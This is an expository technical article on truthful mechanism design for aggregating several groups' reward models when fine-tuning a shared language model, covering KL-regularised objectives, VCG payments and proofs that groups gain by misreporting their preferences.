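# Truthful Aggregation of Conflicting Group Reward Models When Fine-Tuning a Shared Language Model

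## The setting: several groups, one model, private preferences

After its first, general round of training, a language model can continue almost any text. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it. When several groups share one model and disagree about which answers are good, the developer has to combine their preferences, and a group that knows how this is done may do better by exaggerating its preferences when it reports them. Truthful aggregation aims to combine the groups' reports in a way that removes this incentive. It belongs to mechanism design, a branch of economics that Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, describes as having "an engineering perspective". Its practitioners start from the outcome they want and look for rules under which self-interested people with private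 preferences will produce it.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

Most people cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score, but they can easily say which of two paragraphs they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from that observation (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score how good each response is. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response $x$ to response $y$ depends only on the gap between their rewards, $r(x) - r(y)$. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent of choices go to $x$.

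The language model then trains against these numbers: it produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores are only estimates, though. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, ending up with responses that score well and that nobody likes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model, the one they had before this round of training. Writing $\pi_0$ for the initial model's probabilities and $\pi$ for the trained model's, the quantity to maximise is

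$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. If the initial model gives each of two answers a probability of one half and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. $\lambda$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

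*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a $\lambda$ of only 0.001 and suggested that the penalty might be unnecessary. The penalty matters much more in the theory of group reports, because it limits how far any report can pull the model. RLHF is now part of a wider set of techniques, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls post-training, but the results on truthful reporting rest on this basic objective.

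### Why groups would share a model

The standard method pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model to them. Rawat points out that the pooled score reflects a particular way of combining people's preferences, not a neutral "human preference". The choice of annotators and the fitting method determine how those preferences are combined, even though no one deliberately chose that way of combining them. An alternative is to let each group supply its own reward model and to combine these models openly.

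Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a company that sells this as a service. Their examples are the departments of one firm and the hospitals of one city, which share core values but have different specialities. An emergency department might want short answers with the danger signs first, while a rehabilitation clinic might prefer unhurried explanations. Training a separate model for each group would cost too much and may raise privacy problems. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes training arrangements in which institutions that cannot pool their raw data keep their reward signals in-house. The provider then has little to rely on except what the groups report about their preferences.

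### The reporting game

Sun and colleagues, a team from Peking University, Inria and Microsoft Research Asia, model the situation as a game in a paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Most of the later results in this field are easiest to state in terms of this game.

There is one provider and $n$ groups. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members, all with the same reward model $r_i$. Only the group knows $w_i$ and $r_i$, but everyone knows the largest size a group may report. The provider owns an initial model that gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

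The provider first announces two rules. The training rule maps the initial model and the groups' reports to a trained model, and the payment rule maps the same information to a charge for each group. After seeing both rules, each group reports a reward model and a group size, either of which may be false. The provider then trains the model as announced, gives all members of all groups access to it, and collects each group's charge once. The provider may set all charges to zero, as in most existing algorithms for combining reward models, whose designers assume that the reports are true.

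What does a group get out of this? Its valuation is the expected reward, by its true reward model, of the responses that the trained model produces:

$$v_i(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r_i(x).$$

Each member of group $i$ gains $v_i(\pi)$, so the whole group gains $w_i v_i(\pi)$. The group's utility is that gain minus the charge $p_i$, so $u_i = w_i v_i(\pi) - p_i$.

Suppose a clinic with three members gives three possible answers rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the trained model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The clinic's valuation is its expected reward, 0.65, so its total gain across three members is 1.95. After a charge of 0.4, its utility is 1.55. Now suppose the clinic lies, which shifts the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and raises its total gain to 2.25. Whether the clinic benefits from lying depends on the payment rule. If the charge stays at 0.4, its utility rises to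 1.85, but if the charge increases to 0.8, its utility is 1.45, which is less than it would have had by being honest.

Subtracting a charge from a reward assumes that both are in the same unit. Economists call utilities of this form quasilinear. Nisan describes money in this role as a yardstick that measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another, and that people can also transfer. The assumption is easy to accept for auctions but harder to accept for reward models, whose outputs are not naturally measured in money.

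As further simplifications, the game treats each prompt separately and assumes that the trained model can take on any distribution over responses. A real network has less freedom, since training that changes its answers to one prompt will usually change its answers to others.

Two properties serve as the standard for a pair of rules. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if truthful reporting is best for each group whatever the others report. In symbols, for every group, every true reward model and size, every possible lie, every set of reports by the others and every initial model,

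$$u_i(\text{truth}, \text{others' reports}) \;\ge\; u_i(\text{lie}, \text{others' reports}).$$

This condition is demanding, and it spares each group from guessing what the others want or whether they are lying. Because the inequality is weak, some lies may do as well as the truth, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) note of the same definition in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. The other property, individual rationality, means that a group that reports truthfully never ends with negative utility, so it has no reason to regret taking part.

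These two properties do not guarantee a good model, since a provider who ignores all reports, charges nothing and returns the initial model satisfies both. It is harder to satisfy them with a training rule that serves the groups. Sun and colleagues concentrate on welfare-maximising rules, which choose the model with the highest weighted sum of valuations after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

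### Why reports need a bound

*Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* gives an example of what happens when reports have no limits. Three friends must agree on how many guests to invite. Archie would like 20, Betty 40 and Veronica 60, and each is less happy the further the number is from their ideal. Their total satisfaction is highest at the average of the three ideals, which is 40.

Suppose they use the average of their reports, and nobody pays anything. Veronica can get her 60 guests by reporting 120. Archie can bring the number back to 20 by reporting −100, after which Veronica needs to report 240. No pair of reports would lead both to stop. If reports were limited to between 0 and 60, the escalation would end, but they would still have reason to misreport.

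A group could outweigh all the others by multiplying its rewards by a thousand. The comparisons used to train reward models also do not fully determine the rewards, since rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. Sun and colleagues therefore accept only rewards reported in a standard form. No reward may be negative, and either the largest reward equals 1 or the rewards of all possible responses sum to 1. If the only three possible responses have raw scores of 6, 3 and 1, these become 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 in the first version, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second. Most of their results hold under both versions.

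Fixing the sum rather than the maximum favours groups with narrow tastes. Suppose one group likes a single response, another likes four responses equally, and neither values any other response. When the maximum is 1, each group can assign 1 to every response it likes. When the sum is 1, the second group can assign only a quarter to each of its four responses, so its valuation can never exceed a quarter, even if the model produces only responses it likes.

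Neither version forces groups to be honest. A group whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.2 can report 1, 0.5 and 0 and still satisfy the rule that fixes the maximum. The bound limits how far a group can misreport, so one can ask which lie is best and how much it gains.

### Three numbers called "weight"

Writers on this subject use "weight" to mean a group's true size, the size it reports, or a multiplier that the provider picks. Confusing these meanings makes the incentive results hard to follow.

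A group's true size enters its utility, because every member benefits from the trained model. The training rule and the payment rule use the reported size. If the three-member clinic reports five members, the provider multiplies its rewards by five when training the model, but the clinic's own gain still covers three people. A provider might also decide to count emergency services double. The clinic's rewards would then be multiplied by ten in the training objective, and the clinic could not change the policy factor of two through its report. Sun and colleagues' objective contains no such policy multiplier. In their model, the group weight, the number that multiplies a group's reward in the training objective, is the reported size.

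Sizes are whole numbers up to the public limit, and groups may overstate them to gain influence. A provider could often check a group's size against a payroll, but it cannot check preferences this way. Sun and colleagues also treat the special case in which everyone knows that each group has one member. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is a separate number that applies to the whole objective. If all groups double their reported sizes, their relative influence stays the same, but the effect on training is the same as halving $\lambda$, so the model moves further from where it started.

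### The pivot payment: where to put a street lamp

The standard way to give people an incentive to report their preferences honestly is much older than language models. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the idea to Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973) and trace its origins to Vickrey's work of 1961. It is called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, after all three. The example below takes its numbers from Nebel and Mattmüller's *Game Theory* (2019) and adds a street for illustration. Two neighbours, Ann and Ben, will get one street lamp, at either the north end or the south end, and each puts a money value on both locations.

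| | North end | South end |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 19 | 17 |

The north end has the higher total, so the lamp goes there if everyone reports honestly. But if the council just adds up what the neighbours tell it, Ben can gain by exaggerating. He claims that the south end is worth 20 to him, which raises the south's total to 22, and he gets a lamp worth 15 to him instead of 9. If Ann expects this, she will claim 100 for the north.

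The pivot payment charges each person the loss their presence causes the others. Without Ann, the council would have chosen the south end, which Ben values at 15. With her, it chooses the north end, which he values at 9. Ann pays the difference, 6, and keeps 10 − 6 = 4. Ben pays nothing because the council would have chosen the north end without him.

Ben no longer gains by lying. If he claims 20 and moves the lamp south, Ann's value drops from 10 to 2, so he owes 8. He ends up with 15 − 8 = 7, less than the 9 he gets by telling the truth. Ann cannot gain by lying either. A larger claim changes neither the lamp's place nor her charge. A claim small enough to move the lamp south saves her the charge of 6, but the lamp is then worth only 2 to her, less than the 10 − 6 = 4 she gets by telling the truth.

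In general, a person's utility under this rule equals his own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a sum that his report cannot affect. He therefore wants the council to choose the option with the highest total of his true value and the others' reports, and the council does this when he reports truthfully. The argument also holds when the options form a continuous range, as the probabilities of a language model do. In the party example, honest reports lead to 40 guests. Archie and Veronica pay 100 each because their reports moved the number away from what the other two would have chosen. Betty pays nothing because her ideal is the average of the others'. For fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues adapt the payment to include the KL penalty, which belongs to no group.

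The non-negative rewards also rule out a problem that Osborne and Rubinstein describe, in which one of five people would lose 5 from a project and the others would gain 1 each. The objector stops the project, pays 4 for doing so, and ends up worse off than if the project had never been proposed. Nebel and Mattmüller prove that this cannot happen when nobody assigns a negative value to any option.

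Another drawback is that the money has to leave the group, because if the organiser hands it back in equal shares, people can profit by lying to raise what others pay. In the party example, the friends lose 200 in all. With 21 hosts of the same three types, the total loss falls to 140, or 10 for each host who pays.

Osborne and Rubinstein also object to adding up money values when some people are rich. Two wealthy supporters who would pay 100 each outweigh 99 poor opponents who could pay only 1 each, and the wealthy supporters are charged nothing. In the version of Sun and colleagues' game that fixes the maximum, a rich hospital cannot outbid a poor one this way, because neither hospital's favourite response may count for more than 1 per member. But this version assumes that 1 is worth the same amount of money to both hospitals, and the way reward models learn from comparisons gives no reason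 to think so.

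## How the combined objective shapes the trained model

A group can judge whether a lie pays only if it knows how its report changes the model. Under the welfare-maximising rule with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the answer. The provider first adds up the reported rewards, weighted by group size, into a combined score for each response:

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x).$$

It then trains on this score as it would on a single reward, maximising $\sum_x \pi(x)\, S(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$.

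*The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding the rewards, rather than combining them some other way, by appealing to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. Suppose also that society's preferences treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. If each member counts once, a group's weight in that sum is its size. The theorem does not determine how to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Sun and colleagues' standard form for rewards sets that scale by convention.

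### The closed form

The best model multiplies each response's initial probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{S(x)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{S(y)/\lambda}.$$

The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the score gives $S(x) = \lambda \log\big(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)\big) + \lambda \log Z$. After substituting this into the objective, the terms containing $\pi_0$ cancel, and what remains is

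$$\lambda \log Z \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and the objective equals $\lambda \log Z$ there.

Scores affect the trained model only through their differences, so a group that adds the same constant to all its rewards changes nothing. If $x$ scores $\lambda$ higher than $y$, training multiplies the odds of $x$ against $y$ by $e$, about 2.72. The initial model also matters. A response that starts out a million times rarer than another must score about $13.8\lambda$ higher to become equally likely. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by showing that, among all models that achieve a given expected reward, the one closest to the initial model in KL divergence has this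 exponential form.

### An example with three responses

Suppose an emergency department with two members and a rehabilitation clinic with one member share a model, and a prompt has three possible responses. Response $a$ is a short list of danger signs, $c$ is an unhurried explanation, and $b$ is in between. The initial model produces each response a third of the time, and $\lambda = 1$. Both groups report truthfully.

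| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (weight 2), reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 (weight 1), reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Combined score $S$ | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $e^{S}$ | 9.03 | 6.05 | 4.06 |
| Trained probability | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |

Both groups had a valuation of 0.6 under the initial model. After training, group 1's is 0.704 and group 2's is 0.496. The weighted sum is $2 \times 0.704 + 0.496 = 1.904$, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.051 gives an objective of 1.853. The formula for the optimal value gives the same number, since $Z$, the average of the three exponentials, is 6.377 and its logarithm is 1.853. The initial model scores 1.8, so training adds only about 0.053 to the objective, while raising the valuation of each member of group 1 by about 0.1 and lowering that of each member of group 2 by the same amount.

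### When the compromise gains

Response $b$ lost ground in this example, though neither group dislikes it. No choice of weights or $\lambda$ would have helped it. Its score always lies exactly halfway between those of $a$ and $c$, and its trained probability is

$$\pi^*(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d} + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \frac{0.4\,(w_1 - w_2)}{\lambda},$$

which is never more than a third. With equal weights the three scores tie, and the model stays as it was. Otherwise the larger group's favourite takes probability from the other two responses, and it takes more as $\lambda$ falls.

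| Setting | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, any $\lambda$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Weights 2 and 1, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.611 | 0.589 |
| Weights 2 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.704 | 0.496 |
| Weights 2 and 1, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.606 | 0.272 | 0.122 | 0.793 | 0.407 |
| Weights 2 and 1, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.940 | 0.260 |

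The compromise $b$ does better if both groups value it a little more. At a reward of 0.7 from each, it scores 2.1, which is above the average of the three responses but still below the 2.2 of $a$. Its probability is 0.384 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.405 at $\lambda = 0.5$, but only 0.269 at $\lambda = 0.1$. This is because a large $\lambda$ raises the probability of every response that scores above average, while a small $\lambda$ raises only that of the top scorer. For $b$ to score highest at weights 2 and 1, both groups must value it at more than 0.733.

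A strongly tilted model is also hard to reuse. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that concentrating a model on one fixed weighting of objectives makes it less useful when the weighting later changes. In the example, if the clinic grows and the weights become 1 and 2, the model trained for the old weights at $\lambda = 1$ has a weighted valuation of 1.70 under the new ones, and the model trained at $\lambda = 0.2$ has 1.46. Both are below the initial model's 1.8.

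### Adding groups weakens the penalty

Adding groups weakens the penalty, just as reporting larger sizes does. If $W$ is the total weight, the provider in effect maximises the average reward with a penalty of strength $\lambda / W$. If nine more pairs of groups join, each with the same sizes and preferences as the first pair, the total weight rises from 3 to 30 and the probability of $a$ rises from 0.472 to 0.982.

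A provider that averaged the rewards would get 0.379, 0.331 and 0.290 for the three responses, regardless of how many identical pairs took part. Both conventions are valid, but a value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret without knowing which one is in use. A provider that sums the rewards and wants to keep the model equally close to its starting point as the total weight grows has to raise $\lambda$ in proportion to that weight.

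### What the optimal value contains

The quantity $\lambda \log Z$ also records how sensitive the model is to each group. Its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is group $i$'s valuation $v_i(\pi^*)$. Differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_i)}{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\lambda},$$

where the variance and covariance are over responses drawn from the trained model. A variance cannot be negative, so more weight never lowers a group's own valuation. Extra weight for one group helps another when the two tend to like the same responses and hurts it when their tastes are opposed. In the example a third member would raise group 1's valuation from 0.704 to 0.793 and lower group 2's by the same amount.

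### Penalties other than KL

Sun and colleagues allow a whole family of penalties of the form $\sum_x \pi_0(x) f\big(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)\big)$, where $f$ is convex, $f(1) = 0$, and $\lambda$ is part of $f$. At an optimum that gives every response some probability, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help. The score minus the marginal penalty must therefore equal the same number $\mu$ for every response:

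$$S(x) - f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right) = \mu \quad \text{for all } x.$$

With $f(t) = \lambda t \log t$, this condition yields the exponential formula. The chi-squared penalty, $f(t) = \lambda (t-1)^2$, yields a straight line instead. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, $\mu$ equals the average score under the initial model, $\bar S$, and

$$\pi^*(x) = \pi_0(x)\left(1 + \frac{S(x) - \bar S}{2\lambda}\right).$$

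With the chi-squared penalty at $\lambda = 1$, the three responses have probabilities 0.400, 0.333 and 0.267. These are almost the same as with the KL penalty at $\lambda = 2$, because the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence for small changes in the probabilities. The results differ more when the tilt is strong. Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability of $c$ reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.2$, and the straight-line formula would make it negative below that value. Sun and colleagues assume a $\lambda$ large enough to avoid this. The assumption is unnecessary with the KL penalty, since an exponential is never zero.

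### Max-min and Nash welfare

A weighted sum can leave a small group badly off as long as a large one gains enough. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, compare it with two standard alternatives from welfare economics. The max-min objective, also called egalitarian, judges a model by the group that it serves worst,

$$\min_i v_i(\pi),$$

while Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the $n$ groups' valuations,

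$$\Big(\prod_i v_i(\pi)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Both definitions count the groups equally, but one can weight Nash welfare by raising each valuation to the power of the group's size.

In the original example, neither equal-weight objective would change the model at all. The two groups' rewards for any response add up to 1.2, so no model can give both groups more than the 0.6 they start with. The version in which both groups value $b$ at 0.7 separates the objectives better. Leaving out the penalty, so that only the objective decides, the best models are these:

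| Objective | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Nash, weights 2 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Max-min | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Maximizing the weighted sum sacrifices group 2 to raise the total only from 2.1 to 2.2. Nash welfare mostly avoids this, because near its optimum each group has weight $w_i / v_i$, so a group counts for more when it is doing badly. Max-min does not take the difference in size into account, and providers will disagree about whether that is a merit or a reason to reject it.

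Unlike the sum, Nash welfare has the drawback that adding a constant to every reward can change the resulting model. If both groups add 1 to every reward, they still prefer the same responses by the same margins, but the Nash share of $a$ in the table rises from 16 to 38 per cent. Comparisons between responses cannot reveal this constant. Zhong and colleagues fix it in advance and note that a different choice may lead to a different model. Their guarantees for learned rewards cover only models that give one fixed response to each prompt, which excludes the 16–84 mixture in the table.

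In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the max-min objective with a KL penalty. At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model towards that group's preferences. If the groups are unlabelled, the algorithm first clusters the annotators and fits a reward model to each cluster. On one set of opposed preferences, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the model it started from in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, fitted to data in which the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers, and there were only 50 test prompts, so the 15-point gap for the minority is some evidence of a real difference, but the two-point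 gap for the majority is very little. Sun and colleagues point out that neither max-min nor Nash welfare can be written as a sum of one term per group, which their payment rule requires.

### Interference during training

The closed form describes a model that can represent any distribution and has reached its optimum. Real training moves toward that optimum in small steps and may never reach it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study what happens during this process. They call it cross-objective interference when training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse.

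Part of the pattern follows from the exponential formula. For a small step of size $\eta$, which plays the role of $1/\lambda$, Lu and Jiang prove that the expected reward on objective $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, S),$$

with responses drawn from the current model. An objective improves if the responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on it. In the three-response example the covariances at the start are +0.107 for group 1 and −0.107 for group 2. The full move at $\lambda = 1$ changes their valuations by +0.104 and −0.104, so the approximation is good even for a step of that size.

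The groups' interests there were strictly opposed, whereas Lu and Jiang tested objectives that a model could in principle satisfy together, such as giving correct, short and clear answers to mathematics problems. They tried nine established ways of combining objectives, some of which adjust the weights during training. Of 30 training runs on the mathematics problems, 19 showed interference, and accuracy suffered each time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 53.5 per cent of problems correctly when trained for accuracy alone, but 35.9 per cent when trained for all three objectives with a fixed weighted sum. In a summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (word fragments) to about 4 and covered far less of the source.

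The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen2.5 models, while on a Qwen3 model of similar size most methods improved all three objectives. The covariance formula does not fully explain these results, since accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 in runs where the covariance was almost never negative. The formula describes one training step, and the combined effect of many steps can differ from what any single step would suggest. Lu and Jiang propose that training can also stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, for example when the model rarely produces the best answer.

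The proposed remedy raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. In the most favourable setting, this lifted final accuracy from 35.8 to 43.5 per cent, but it did not stop the summaries from collapsing. Accuracy ended up with 74 per cent of the total weight in that setting. A developer may accept such drift when the objectives are qualities such as brevity. But if the weights represent group sizes, changing them during training means that the provider no longer maximises the objective it announced.

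### Pooling everyone's labels into one reward model

All of this assumes that each group supplies its own reward model, whereas the usual method pools everyone's comparisons to train one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the pooled model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Training then raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring responses by the largest factors.

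The exponential tilt can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. If two thirds of people prefer $x$ to $y$ and the initial model produces both equally often, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 2$, and the trained model produces $x$ rather than $y$ at odds of $2^{1/\lambda}$ to 1. These odds match the two-to-one split at $\lambda = 1$ but reach 1,024 to 1 at $\lambda = 0.1$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method amplifies majorities in this way "by several orders of magnitude". It traces the effect to the KL penalty, which controls both the variety of the model's answers and their closeness to the initial model, and proposes a separate setting for each.

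Pooling also discards how strong each preference is and who holds it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and gives them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, while the other half has the reverse preferences. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so the fitted model rates all three equally. Training may then settle on A or C by chance, which gives half the population a reward of 0, even though B would give everyone ½. Combining separate reward models by max-min or Nash welfare would select B.

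This seems to conflict with the survey by Halpern and colleagues, who say that Borda scores favour compromises, but the difference comes from which responses are compared. If the comparison also includes a mediocre response D that both halves rank just below B, then B, the compromise, beats a random alternative two thirds of the time, while A and C each do so half the time. The outcome therefore depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues also warn that adding near-copies of an existing response can change the learned rewards.

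A worse failure appears when the reward model cannot give every response its own score. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, can rank two responses wrongly even when everyone agrees on their order and training is perfect. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with a single voter. Put into numbers, their example has three responses with two features each: $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.01, 0.01)$. The voter weights the features by 0.5 and 1, and so ranks $c$ slightly above $b$. The reward model's two weights must have squares that sum to 1. The comparisons of $a$ with the other two responses involve large differences, nearly all in the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the weight there. The model then scores $c$ at about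 −0.01, below $b$.

With several voters, the weights need no explicit limit because each disputed comparison penalises a large reward gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can still reverse a unanimous preference. For polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a set of responses on which two blocs, with two thirds and one third of the voters, agree about a single pair and the fitted reward still reverses it. A similar result holds for small neural networks with one hidden layer. For linear rewards, they recover unanimity by using comparisons that have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions, though the fitted model can still overrule a consistent majority.

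These proofs show that violations can happen but give little indication of how often they do. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, studied real data with labels from individual annotators. They added a correction to each response's linear score and searched for rewards that respect unanimous and majority preferences with the smallest possible corrections. They also penalised the linear part for each comparison it got wrong on its own, because the corrections are useless for responses the model has never seen. On a dataset of machine-assisted deliberation, the linear part produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations than the standard fit, so most violations remained.

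Adding separate reward models avoids the problem at the stage where preferences are combined. If every group's reported rewards rank $x$ above $y$, then $S$ does too, and training multiplies the probability of $x$ by a larger factor than that of $y$. The trained model may still produce $y$ more often if the initial model strongly favoured it. Adding the rewards also does not correct errors within a group's own reward model. The single-voter example shows that such a model can misorder two responses even when nobody disagrees or lies.

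## Proofs that groups gain by misreporting when nothing is charged

Sun and colleagues prove that under the welfare-maximising rule without charges, almost any group can get a model it prefers by misreporting its rewards. For many groups, one simple misreport works whatever the other groups report.

### Understating the least-liked response

Theorem 4.2 of Sun and colleagues covers groups that misreport their rewards but not their sizes. It assumes that the trained model gives every response a positive probability. A group that values all responses equally gets the same valuation from every model, so it cannot gain by lying. Any other group whose lowest reward is above zero can gain by misreporting its rewards, whatever the other groups report and whatever the initial model is.

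Suppose first that the provider fixes the largest reward at 1. The group lowers its reported reward for its least-liked response, $z$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which is possible because the true reward is positive. The score of $z$ falls by $w_i\varepsilon$, and all other scores stay the same. The optimality condition from the previous section must still hold, so the score minus the marginal penalty equals the same number $\mu$ for every response, though $\mu$ may change.

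For every response except $z$, only $\mu$ has changed, so the probabilities of these responses all rise, all fall or all stay the same. If they fell or stayed the same, $\mu$ would be at least as high as before, and $z$, whose score is now lower, would lose probability too. The probabilities would then add up to less than 1, which is impossible. So every other response gains probability and $z$ loses it. The lie moves probability from the group's worst response to responses the group likes at least as much, some of them more.

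If the provider fixes the sum of the rewards instead, the group adds the $\varepsilon$ it takes from $z$ to its favourite response. The favourite then gains probability and $z$ loses it, while the remaining responses either all gain or all lose probability. Any probability they lose goes to the favourite, and any they gain comes from $z$, so the group's valuation rises in both cases.

In the running example, the emergency department (group 1) can cut its reported reward for the unhurried explanation, $c$, from 0.2 to 0. If the clinic (group 2) is honest, this raises group 1's valuation from 0.704 to 0.742.

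The argument requires the marginal penalty $f'$ to be strictly increasing, as it is for the KL and chi-squared penalties. The conclusion can fail for the total variation penalty, $f(t) = \lambda|t-1|$, which Sun and colleagues also allow. Moving a probability of $\delta$ from one response to another then incurs a penalty of $2\lambda\delta$. If $2\lambda$ exceeds every possible gap between scores, fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged whatever the groups report, so no group can gain by misreporting.

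### When the lowest reward is already zero

A provider could block this lie by requiring every report to run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. A group could then gain only by lying about the responses in between, and Theorem 4.3 covers that case. It requires a penalty whose curvature $f''$ is continuous and stays above some positive number. For each response $z$, Sun and colleagues define

$$t(z) = \sum_x \big(r_i(z) - r_i(x)\big)\, \frac{\pi_0(x)}{f''\big(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)\big)},$$

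where $\pi$ is the model that results from an honest report. The sign of $t(z)$ shows which way to lie. If $t(z)$ is positive, a slightly higher report on $z$ raises the group's valuation, and if it is negative, a slightly lower one does. So when the provider fixes the largest reward, honesty is not optimal if any response has a true reward strictly between 0 and 1 and a $t(z)$ other than zero.

The formula becomes much simpler for the two most familiar penalties. With KL, $f''(t) = \lambda/t$, and the sum reduces to

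$$t(z) = \frac{r_i(z) - v_i(\pi)}{\lambda},$$

so the sign depends only on whether the response is better or worse for the group than what the trained model delivers on average. With chi-squared, $f''$ is the constant $2\lambda$, and the comparison is with the initial model's average instead.

The theorem is weaker when the provider fixes the sum. If $t(z)$ is negative, the group can shift reward from $z$ to its favourite. If $t(z)$ is positive, the group must take the extra reward from another response, and the theorem covers only some of these cases. Under the KL penalty, it requires that the other response have a positive reward no higher than that of $z$ and that the trained model produce it less often than $z$.

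### The gradient under the KL penalty

The exponential formula also shows how much each lie is worth. Suppose group $i$ raises its reported reward for $x$ by a small $\varepsilon$, so that the score of $x$ rises by $w_i\varepsilon$. The probability of $x$ rises by about $(w_i\varepsilon/\lambda)\,\pi(x)\,(1-\pi(x))$, and every other response $y$ loses about $(w_i\varepsilon/\lambda)\,\pi(x)\,\pi(y)$. Weighting these changes by the group's true rewards, and writing $\tilde r_i$ for its report, gives

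$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \tilde r_i(x)} = \frac{w_i}{\lambda}\,\pi(x)\,\big(r_i(x) - v_i(\pi)\big).$$

A group should therefore overstate its reward for every response that is better than its current valuation and understate its reward for every response that is worse. Misreporting has the largest effect when the response is common.

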